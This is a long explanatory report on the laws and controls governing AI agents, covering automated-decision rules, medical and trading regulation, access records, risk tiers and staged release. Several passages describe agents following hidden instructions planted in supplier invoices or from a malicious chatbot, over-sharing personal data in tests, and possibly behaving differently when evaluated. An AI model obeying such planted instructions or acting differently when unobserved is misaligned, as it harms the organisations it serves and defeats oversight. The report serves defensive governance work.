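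The leading case on whether a business can avoid Article 22 by having software produce a recommendation and leaving the decision to somebody else is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked what data the agency held, it disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions.

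The Court rejected that argument and read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Both sides accepted that the scoring was automated. The German court had found that banks refused consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself significantly affected the applicant. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is already an automated decision under Article 22.

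The Court was also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score to the applicant. The bank would have to explain it but could not, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless one of the exceptions covered it. The German court seriously doubted that the national law on scoring provided one.

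An agent that only drafts can therefore make decisions in the legal sense. Suppose a recruitment company's agent ranks applicants and sends the ranking to an employer, who interviews the top ten and rejects everyone else. If the employer almost always follows the ranking, the case looks much like SCHUFA's, and the recruitment company can't avoid Article 22 by pointing out that the employer sends the rejections.

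The judgment does not make every influential recommendation a decision. It concerned three parties, and the gap in protection arose because one company produced the score and another refused the loan. When an employer's own agent ranks applicants for the employer's manager, a court can ask more directly whether the manager's review was real. A high rate of agreement between the manager and the agent does not answer that question, just as a high approval rate does not show that the payments clerk is careless.

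### The UK's revised rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its version. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive approach based on safeguards. An organisation may now make significant decisions about people automatically if it tells them about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

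These safeguards apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in a decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets that phrase in draft guidance published in March, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the guidance, a reviewer should be able to change the outcome, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the data behind the decision. The review has to happen before the organisation applies the decision to the person. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

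The ICO also says that occasional spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. It gives the example of a factory worker whose pay for each shift depends on an algorithm's predictions about his productivity. If a factory had 400 such workers and a manager carefully reviewed the pay of 40, the pay decisions for the other 360 would still be solely automated. A random audit can be a good way to measure how often an agent is wrong, but it does not add human involvement to the decisions left out of the sample.

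But not every automatic result counts as a decision. A shop that accepts only certain payment cards has made the decision, and its software applies the rule. By the same reasoning, the accounting system makes no decision about a sole trader when it blocks the agent from paying her more than $5,000. If the agent analyses her past invoices, concludes that she is probably a fraudster and stops all her payments, it is evaluating her and making a decision. Whether that decision is significant depends on how it affects her. The ICO says an automatic freeze on a bank account can be significant, and a sole trader who gets most of her income from one customer could be in a similar position.

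The ICO has not finalised this guidance, which will also feed into a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, as will the ICO when enforcing the law, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The Act is already binding, but the draft guidance only shows how the ICO currently interprets it. Because the SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, UK courts may consider it but do not have to follow it.

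### What data protection regulators expect of agents

Most examples in the ICO's draft guidance involve one system making one decision, but an agent may take dozens of steps. In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on agents and set out its current expectations. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO wants organisations to assess the whole workflow, because human input at one point in a chain of machine decisions is not necessarily meaningful. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, another ranks the applicants and a third writes the rejection emails. A manager who reads and approves every email may improve the wording without considering whether the right people are being rejected.

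The regulator also expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what an agent did. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, among 30 requests for evidence, the regulator asked for examples of tamper-evident records that identify the agent behind each action, and asked how logs can support decisions made in several stages. Such a log could show that the manager saw only the finished emails, but it would be weaker evidence of how carefully he read them.

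Deciding who is legally responsible is harder when several companies supply parts of an agent. Data protection law places most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Some developers have told the ICO that they are controllers only for building and maintaining their systems. The ICO replies that a company that sets an agent's permissions and access controls may be helping to decide how the agent uses data, and so may share the controller's responsibilities.

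A user's instruction also doesn't make everything an agent does with personal data lawful. If the clerk asks the agent to pay a sole trader's invoice, the company has a good reason to use her bank details. If the agent then decides to look through her social media for signs of financial trouble, the clerk's request doesn't provide a legal basis for that. The ICO says an agent's ability to find a new use for data does not make that use compatible with the original purpose.

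Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, reached similar conclusions in February in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), an introduction to the issues agents raise under the EU GDPR. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* describes each call to an outside tool as in effect a partial export of data, which the controller may not notice. Iglesias explains in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that the AEPD also expects controllers to document these data flows. For the payment agent, that would include its web searches about suppliers as well as the payments.

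None of these documents creates new duties. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, points out that the ICO's call for evidence is not binding, although it shows where the regulator is likely to set limits. The call closed on 20 November, and the ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027, according to Malcolm (2026) in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*. The EDPB (2026), the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, promised joint guidelines with the European Commission on how data protection law fits with the EU AI Act. These guidelines could help companies because the two laws treat human review differently.

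### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Others are high-risk because of what they are used for, for example in recruitment, education, law enforcement or assessing people's creditworthiness. An agent that only matches and pays suppliers' invoices would not normally count as high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants would.

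The Act also distinguishes assistance from decisions. Under Article 6, a system whose use is listed as high-risk can be exempt from that category if it poses no significant risk and, for example, performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for an assessment. A system that converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants probably would not. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things like their performance or reliability.

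Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output, but two people must confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

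Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. When a system with one of the listed uses makes or helps to make decisions about people, the deployer generally has to tell those people that the system is being used.

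This last duty makes a nominal reviewer less useful to an employer. The employer has to tell applicants that it used a hiring agent whether a manager reads the agent's ranking carefully or approves it unread. But compliance with the AI Act doesn't establish compliance with the GDPR. An employer might supervise an agent, sample its output and be able to stop it. That oversight could be appropriate under Article 14 of the AI Act, but decisions on applications nobody reviewed would still be solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

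An amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for systems with the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for those in regulated products. The GDPR already applies, so an employer that uses an agent to reject applicants can't wait until December 2027 to consider Article 22.

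### Medical advice and prescriptions

American medical device law depends partly on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which can spare its developer from having to obtain permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four conditions:

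- It does not process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from another device that measures the body.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

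Suppose an agent recommends a lower dose of a drug because a patient's kidneys are working poorly. It might qualify for the exclusion if it shows the doctor the blood test result, the current dose and the relevant guideline, so that she can judge the recommendation for herself. An agent that gives the same advice directly to the patient would not qualify, because it is not advising a professional. An agent that analyses a CT scan would not qualify either, even if it explains its recommendation clearly.

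Moving from drafting to acting can change an agent's legal status. An agent that sends a new prescription to the pharmacy without asking the doctor is no longer just making a recommendation to her, so it can lose the medical device exclusion for software that makes recommendations to doctors. Losing that exclusion does not automatically make the software a medical device, because other exclusions may cover it, including one for administrative work such as billing and scheduling.

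FDA guidance describes what a professional needs for an independent review, including the software's inputs, a plain description of its method and the evidence behind it. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. It said it did not intend to enforce device requirements against certain software of this kind when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance sets out how the FDA plans to apply the statute but, unlike the statute, is not binding.

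The test concerns what developers intend and enable, not what every doctor does. Software that presents its basis clearly could keep its status even if a hurried doctor accepts every recommendation without reviewing it, though the doctor might face a malpractice claim. A language model's account of its own reasoning can be misleading, so developers would do better to show doctors facts and guidelines they can check.

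By contrast, HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, imposes the same duty whether an agent books an appointment itself or a receptionist approves the booking. Hospitals, insurers and others must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the minimum health information necessary for a purpose. An agent that books appointments may need the patient's name and the department, but it rarely needs her psychiatrist's notes.

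The exception for treatment covers only disclosures to a health care provider and requests by one for treatment, so a surgeon can request a patient's full record from another hospital. It doesn't exempt every internal use of records. A hospital still has to identify which members of its workforce need access to which kinds of information, and it would be unwise to assume that an agent may read everything because some of its work involves treatment. An outside company that runs the agent and handles patients' information for the hospital will usually need a contract limiting what it can do with that information.

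### Utah's trial of autonomous prescription renewal

In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which software could renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state agreed to relax certain rules for Doctronic, a health technology company. Its system asks patients with chronic conditions about their health and medication, then decides whether to renew the prescription. The trial covered about 190 common drugs and excluded pain medication, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The system was supposed to refer uncertain cases to a doctor.

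Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the system could renew that class by itself. This is a sensible way to introduce an acting mode, since reviewers can stop errors while the state learns how often they occur. But 250 cases are too few to reveal rare ones. If one renewal in 200 contained a serious error, the chance of seeing none in the first 250 would be

(1 − 1/200)²⁵⁰ ≈ 29%.

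Even if doctors found no serious errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 renewals. They might miss some errors in the cases they reviewed, so the true rate could be even higher.

Doctronic reported that its system's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is encouraging, but the figure came from the company, and urgent care differs from renewing a long-standing prescription. The main danger in a renewal is often a change since the last one, such as a new drug that interacts with the one being renewed or a pregnancy the patient forgot to mention. A test would need to include many such cases to show whether the system asks the right questions.

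Utah's agreement cannot waive federal law, which generally requires a prescription from a practitioner licensed to administer the drug. The state also does not decide whether the FDA should treat the software as a medical device. The trial shows that a state can remove the routine reviewer for a limited list of drugs, but it does not give other companies permission to do the same.

### Payments, trades and accountable managers

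US law on accounting controls does not require a person to approve every transaction. The Securities Exchange Act requires companies with shares registered in the United States to maintain controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A standing rule that an agent may pay matched invoices up to $5,000 is a general authorisation, and a clerk's approval of a $20,000 invoice is a specific one. The Act also requires these companies to compare their records with their actual assets at reasonable intervals.

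Segregation of duties, a common way to meet these requirements, divides a transaction among several people so that one dishonest or careless person cannot carry out and conceal all of it. In the invented company, whoever adds a supplier should not also approve its invoice, release the payment and check the bank statement, so giving all four jobs to one agent would remove the separation.

Giving each job to a different agent only partly restores the separation of duties. Two agents may run on the same model and read the same fraudulent invoice, which could then mislead both. The separation is stronger if an employee adds suppliers, the agent pays them, and an ordinary program compares the payments with the bank's records. The agent then can't create a false supplier and pay it, even when nobody reviews the individual payment.

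Stock trading has stricter rules because mistakes can multiply quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to a market. They must check orders before they reach the market, using controls reasonably designed to block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must generally keep these checks under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

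The rule makes no exception for an order that a person has approved. If a trader types an extra zero and a colleague clicks "confirm", the controls should still reject the order. The same applies to an agent's order, whether or not a person has reviewed it.

A 2012 failure at the trading firm Knight Capital shows why after-the-fact supervision is not enough. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's faulty software sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked it to any system that would block orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million in its first case under the rule.

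FINRA, which supervises US brokers under the SEC's oversight, warned in its 2026 annual oversight report that AI agents might act without human validation, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or take steps that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person involved and how to record and restrict an agent's actions. The report creates no new obligations, but FINRA's existing supervision rules bind brokers whatever technology they use.

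The UK relies more on naming an accountable person. Under its Senior Managers Regime, a regulator can act against a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A bank's head of payments therefore can't avoid responsibility by showing that an agent, or a junior employee who clicked "approve", made the mistake. But the agent's error doesn't automatically make the manager liable. A manager who had tested the agent, limited its permissions and responded to warnings would have a much better defence than one who had only signed a policy.

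The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK finance, has said it does not plan special rules for AI. In March 2026 it published a paper on agents with the ICO and two other regulators. According to Rijo, all four agreed that existing rules on transparency, fairness and consumer protection already apply. That leaves managers with little detail about what counts as a reasonable step. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers responsible for AI.

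The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed more specific guidelines in November 2025. They would cover agents and make boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much harm each could cause, and apply controls in proportion. MAS guidelines are not law, and ignoring them is not an offence, but MAS can take non-compliance into account when judging how risky an institution is.

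### Which rules bind

Companies often receive summaries that mix laws with draft guidance and regulators' suggestions, which they are not currently required to follow. Only some of the binding rules depend on whether a person reviews the agent's output.

| Text | Legal force | Effect of a reviewer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as interpreted in SCHUFA | Binding in the EU | Little protection, since the recommendation itself may be the decision |
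| UK GDPR Articles 22A–22D | Binding since February 2026 | None, because involvement must be meaningful |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | Binding law, but the duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | The duties still apply, and the reviewer may breach them |
| US exclusion for clinical software | Binding | May not affect the software's status, which depends on its intended use |
| HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule | Binding | None |
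| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Binding | None |
| ICO and AEPD documents on agents | Advice on binding law | Not applicable |
| FINRA's report and MAS's proposed guidelines | Advice | Not applicable |

The Court's interpretation in SCHUFA binds other national courts in the EU that face the same issue, according to the CJEU's press release. A regulator's published advice can also matter in practice, because a company that ignored it would find it harder to argue that it had acted reasonably.

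### Do these rules reward token review?

Critics can fairly object that a law restricting "solely automated" decisions encourages companies to add a person who does nothing useful. Suppose a UK lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. If it admits that its decisions are automated, it has to offer applicants human intervention. If 2% ask for it and each case takes half an hour, that adds 100 hours of work. Having someone glance at every application for ten seconds and click "approve" would take only 28 hours, while reviewing each one properly for ten minutes would take almost 1,700.

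Token review is therefore the cheapest option if nobody discovers it. It is also illegal under the UK test, because the decisions remain solely automated and the lender has withheld the safeguards. Applicants are unlikely to find out, because those who believe a person considered their application have less reason to ask for human intervention.

In a study of recruitment, the ICO found that many organisations claiming to have human review carried it out superficially or inconsistently, according to Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026). Some applicants therefore faced automated decisions without knowing it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence of inconsistent human involvement. These findings do not show that companies added reviewers to avoid the law. Many may have intended a real review but given their staff too little time, and the experiments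 on approval fatigue suggest this can easily happen.

In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with an AI system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, as Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) recounts. The UK definition now makes that principle explicit by requiring meaningful human involvement. But the recruitment findings came seven years after the warning, so telling companies that token review doesn't count has evidently not been enough to stop it.

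The UK reform may reduce the incentive to claim that a person decided, because a lender can now admit to automating most decisions and provide safeguards. An EU lender that admits this may have to stop unless one of Article 22's exceptions applies, so it has more to gain from claiming human involvement. But under the UK reform, some people who would previously have been entitled to a human decision now have to ask for one, and not everyone who receives a wrong decision will ask.

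Rules that apply whether or not a person reviews the output avoid most of this problem. A broker gains nothing under Rule 15c3-5 by adding someone to click through an agent's orders, and an employer that uses a high-risk hiring system will have to tell applicants about it even if a person reviews its output. The American exclusion for clinical software is more vulnerable, because it depends on giving doctors the means to review a recommendation, even if they never use them.

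When a law depends on human review, regulators must decide what evidence of that review to accept. A log showing that a manager approved 500 rejections doesn't prove that he considered any of them. His response to planted errors, like those that could test the payments clerk, would be better evidence. If he reversed almost none of the agent's wrong rejections of test applications, the employer would have difficulty arguing that a person had been meaningfully involved in the real decisions.

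## What an organisation must settle before granting access

Before the accounts-payable company lets its agent release payments, someone has to decide what the agent may do and agree to take responsibility for the result. The company can write these decisions in an access record, a short document that the agent's owner signs before the IT department issues any credential. The entries have to be specific, such as "$5,000 a payment" rather than "reasonable limits", so that an auditor can compare them with the settings in the accounting system.

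### The payment agent's access record

The company fills in the record once for drafting and again for acting.

| Entry | Drafting | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| **Task and exclusions** | Match invoices to orders and draft payments; no new suppliers or changes of bank details | Also release matched payments of up to $5,000; same exclusions |
| **Accountable owner** | Finance manager for the drafts, clerk for each payment she releases | Finance manager for everything the agent pays |
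| **Data** | Current invoice, its order and delivery record, supplier number, payment terms, past invoice numbers | Unchanged |
| **Permitted actions** | Read these records and save drafts | Also request payments through the policy monitor |
| **Forbidden actions** | Paying, searching the web, sending email, editing supplier records | The same, except that it may pay within its limits |
| **Value and rate limits** | 150 drafts a day | Also $5,000 a payment, $60,000 a day, one payment a minute and one per invoice |
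| **Identity** | Its own account, which cannot pay | Its own account under the finance manager's grant; the monitor holds the payment credential |
| **Approval gates** | Clerk releases every payment | Clerk approves payments above $5,000 and unusual ones; the rest wait overnight |
| **Logs** | Records read, drafts and the clerk's corrections | Also payment requests, the monitor's decisions and whose authority applied |
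| **Stop procedure** | Clerk disables the account and drafts payments herself | Clerk or her deputy blocks the credential and cancels waiting payments |
| **Expiry** | End of the quarter | End of the quarter; the credential works for two hours each working day |
| **Conditions for review** | New model, tool or instructions; more than 2% of drafts wrong | Also five errors in a month's random checks, or any payment outside the limits; back to drafting until the review ends |

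Switching off the confirmation step may take an engineer only a minute, but it changes eleven of the twelve entries. The entry for data stays the same because the agent needs the same records to draft a payment as to make one.

The finance manager signs because he chose to use the agent. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that the business leader who approved an agent's use should own the outcome. If nobody is named, he says, ownership falls to the security team. He would make the head of security responsible for the limits and for how quickly someone can stop the agent. PwC Singapore's case study in IMDA's framework describes a similar division of work for an agent that drafts internal reports. A use-case owner stays accountable for the agent's use, a risk team advises on controls, and the developers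 maintain the guardrails. In the payment company, the head of IT could sign a second line confirming that the accounting system enforces the limits.

Without that enforcement, the record only describes what the agent is meant to do. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data privacy infrastructure, uses its own payroll agent's credential as the record, so the recorded permissions always match those granted. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the expense limits, and the maximum total transfer, which is base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and the agent never receives salaries or bank details. The transfer limit applies only to the total, so by itself it would not stop the system from overpaying one employee and underpaying another.

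An organisation cannot list every action an agent might attempt. IMDA recommends refusing any new kind of action for which the organisation has no approval policy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

### IMDA's risk factors

How strict each entry should be depends on the risk, which IMDA treats as a function of how severe the harm would be (impact) and how probable it is (likelihood). It lists five factors for each:

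| Factor | The risk is higher when | Change when the payment agent starts acting |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact:** domain | Mistakes are costly, or important processes depend on the agent | None |
| **Impact:** sensitive data | The agent can read personal or confidential data, especially if it has lasting memory | None |
| **Impact:** external systems | It can leak data to outside services or disrupt them | Its requests now lead to bank transfers |
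| **Impact:** scope of actions | It can change data, or choose among many actions | It can release money |
| **Impact:** reversibility | People cannot easily undo what it does | The company may not recover a payment |
| **Likelihood:** autonomy | It chooses its own steps | Most payments no longer need approval |
| **Likelihood:** task complexity | The task has many steps or needs difficult analysis | None |
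| **Likelihood:** external systems | It reads material that outsiders can influence | None |
| **Likelihood:** outside provider | The organisation cannot fully see or control how the agent works | None |
| **Likelihood:** system complexity | Several agents interact or decide things together | None |

Three of the four changes increase the impact. A supplier's invoice is no more likely than before to contain a hidden instruction, but if the agent follows one, it can now move money without the clerk's involvement.

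IMDA gives no scores or weights for its factors, so two careful companies could rate the same agent differently. The factors are more useful for comparing two versions of one agent, because they show where the extra risk comes from and so which entries need tightening.

The assessment may also show that the company doesn't need an agent for part of the work. IMDA notes that a fixed, rule-based process suits some tasks better. If a supplier sends its invoices as structured data with an order number, an ordinary program can match and pay them, and there is no model that hidden text could influence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest considering whether a repetitive task is necessary. A supplier that sends 20 small invoices a month might agree to send one combined invoice.

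### Dayos, OCBC and MSD

Dayos, the office software company whose agent handles its internal IT tickets, reduced its assessment to three questions. How bad would a mistake be, can someone undo it, and could a person realistically review each step? It scored every type of ticket on these questions and sorted them into three tiers:

- **Tier 1 (60% of tickets)** covers password resets, access requests and status inquiries. No engineer approves these, but a reviewer audits a sample biweekly.
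- **Tier 2 (30%)** covers work such as diagnosing a failed connection between two systems. An engineer must approve the agent's fix before it runs.
- **Tier 3 (10%)** covers live software releases, security changes and changes to permissions. The agent does none of these.

People set the tiers, but the agent decides how to handle each ticket. An employee could describe a request for administrator rights as a routine access request, and the agent might treat it as Tier 1. Dayos does not explain how it distinguishes an access request from a change to permissions. The safest protection is to give the agent no credential that can make Tier 3 changes, so that a misread ticket produces an error message.

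Dayos also describes every Tier 1 action as reversible. An engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted to the wrong person, but that person may already have copied the files. An action should therefore count as reversible only if the organisation can undo both the setting change and its effects.

The Singapore bank OCBC made one decision for a whole system of agents. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, uses them to read customers' tax filings, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo explaining where each customer's wealth came from. The agents run only when a fixed workflow starts them, and each has a narrow job, such as extracting figures or checking the draft. Staff check the financial information partway through and approve the final memo. The system cannot decide whether to accept a customer or offer credit.

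Dayos's three questions would probably also lead to keeping the system advisory. Accepting a criminal's money is serious and hard to undo, and staff can realistically review each memo because they used to prepare these memos themselves. Two risks remain. The agents read very sensitive documents whether they advise or act, and the protection depends on staff checking the memos properly.

MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, uses five levels of agency to decide how closely to examine each proposed agent. The level depends on factors such as the agent's permissions, the data it can use and the amount of human oversight. Agents at low levels go through a quick review, those at middle levels through an AI impact assessment, and those at higher levels through an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD was still building software to enforce its policies while agents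 run, and intended to have it in place before allowing the higher levels of autonomy. By default, MSD confines agents built into other companies' products to those products.

MSD's method suits a large organisation with many proposals, since it reserves the slowest reviews for the agents that could do the most harm. But it gives each agent a single rating, which can hide differences between its tasks. Dayos's agent, for example, would get one rating even though it handles both status inquiries and failed connections. The accounts-payable company has only one agent, so it would do better to follow Dayos and sort the agent's work into tiers. Matched invoices of up to $5,000 could go in the first tier, larger or unusual ones in the second, and changes to supplier records in the third.

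All three companies described their own systems in their contributions to IMDA's framework. Dayos also sells the platform behind its agent, and says that switching to it took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. None of the companies gives an error rate, so readers cannot tell how well their limits work.

### Can an agent earn autonomy?

Dayos says it will reconsider some Tier 3 work as safeguards improve. Another common idea is to let an agent earn autonomy as a new employee does, with a manager checking everything at first and gradually less. Supervised work shows how the agent handles the company's own invoices, and collecting this evidence adds little risk because the clerk still releases each payment.

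The value of a faultless record depends on its length. If each draft independently has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of n correct drafts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The rule of three estimates the highest likely error rate by dividing three by the number of cases checked without finding an error. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication in a particular operation. After 300 faultless drafts, the agent's error rate is probably no higher than 1%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 faultless drafts, which is six weeks of invoices. Even at 0.1%, the agent would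 make two wrong payments a month, as many as got through when the clerk checked everything.

With an error rate of 1%, the payment agent has only a 5% chance of getting 300 drafts right in a row. One error in 300 drafts would still leave a useful record, since it raises the upper limit on the error rate only from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit is also higher than the most likely error rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such upper limits out of caution can backfire when they feed into later decisions, and recommend combining new results with what is already known. After 300 faultless drafts, a company that treated the 1% limit as the expected rate would plan for 20 wrong payments a month. Suppose an earlier trial of the same agent had found five errors in 500 drafts. If the two trials are comparable, the combined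 rate is five errors in 800 drafts, or about 0.6%, which would mean 12 or 13 wrong payments a month.

"Faultless" here means that the clerk noticed no errors. If she catches a share c of the errors, the limit becomes 3/(n × c). For 300 apparently faultless drafts, the limit is 1.1% if she catches 90% of errors, and 7.4% if she catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. Automation bias can also make the later drafts in a long faultless run weaker evidence than the earlier ones.

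The rule of three does not work for attacks, because it assumes that future invoices will resemble past ones. A fraudster could send honest invoices until the company stops reviewing them, and then send a false one. Even without such planning, attacks may be too rare to appear in the record. If one invoice in 5,000 contained a hidden instruction, a run of 300 would have a 94% chance of including none.

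Unusual but honest invoices cause a similar problem. Suppose one in 1,000 is a credit note in a foreign currency. A batch of 300 invoices has a 74% chance of including none, so the agent could have a perfect record without ever handling one. The company would need 300 of these credit notes to establish that the agent gets no more than 1% of them wrong. At 2,000 invoices a month, they would take twelve and a half years to arrive.

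A record also applies only to the system that produced it. If the provider replaces the model the day after the trial, the company's 300 good results are some evidence about the new version, but nobody knows how much. Adding a tool or rewriting an instruction can have the same effect, as can moving the agent to acting mode, where the clerk no longer corrects it.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. It is not known whether an agent that processes invoices would act differently once the approval step was removed, and a supervised trial cannot rule it out.

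An agent's record under supervision is a good reason to trust it with common, honest invoices, but much less reason to trust it with rare ones, and almost no reason to trust it with invoices from an attacker.

### Tests before release

The company can create test cases that rarely come up in ordinary work. An employee could use a program to generate 300 foreign-currency credit notes and run them through a copy of the accounting system in a day, instead of waiting twelve years for that many to arise. She could also add hidden instructions to some invoices and see what the agent does.

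IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows its procedure, asks for approval when it should, and uses the right tools in the right order. Testers should examine the whole workflow as well as the final result, because an agent may draft the correct payment after opening records it was not supposed to read. They should also repeat each test, since the same input can lead to different behaviour.

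City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, had the consultancy Knovel Engineering test whether its internal agent showed employees only the data they were allowed to see. The test covered seven user accounts and four areas of the business. Knovel logged in to restricted accounts and approached forbidden subjects indirectly over several messages, for example by using a property employee's account to ask about a hotel's revenue. It then compared the answers with those given to an authorised employee. The payment company could run a similar test by logging in as each employee, requesting forbidden payments and checking that the accounting system refuses them.

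Tests can also reveal problems the designers did not expect. Google and several Singapore government bodies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When an agent helped people apply for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it received. In another test, a malicious chatbot told an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and the agent sometimes did. Such tests find only the attacks that testers think to try, so the value and rate limits have to stay in place even after good results.

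### Staged release and withdrawal

A staged release lets an organisation see how an agent performs when it acts without approval, while limiting the organisation's potential losses. IMDA suggests starting with experienced users, safer tools or less important systems. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did all three when it introduced two AI coding assistants in October 2025. It first limited them to its own developers and less critical systems, with no connections to outside tools. GovTech then built central logging and a controlled way to connect approved tools before it began offering the assistants to other agencies. It also learned that developers needed fewer interruptions, so it let some commands run without approval inside an isolated environment.

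The payment company could begin with invoices of up to $500 from long-standing suppliers, with a cap of $8,000 a day. If 40 invoices a day qualify, the agent would need 75 working days to make 3,000 payments. During that time, a complete failure could cost at most $8,000 a day, compared with $60,000 under the full acting record. The company would have evidence from real payments before it raised the limits.

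The record should also state when the company will withdraw the agent's autonomy, so that nobody has to argue about it after something goes wrong. In the example, the clerk checks a random tenth of the 1,800 smaller payments each month, and if she finds five errors, the agent goes back to drafting. If 1% of the payments are wrong and she notices nine errors in ten, she will find five or more in only 2% or 3% of months. If the error rate triples, she has slightly more than an even chance of finding five in a given month. This trigger causes few false alarms but could easily miss a serious decline for a month or two. Lowering it to three errors would expose a decline sooner but interrupt normal work more often.

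A company can return an agent to drafting only if someone is available to review the drafts. For the payment agent, reviewing takes 100 hours a month. If the company has moved the clerk to other work, it must choose between leaving suppliers unpaid and letting a faulty agent continue. IMDA warns that employees can lose the skills they need to do a job by hand. The company should name the people who would take over and every few months have them process a day's invoices without the agent.

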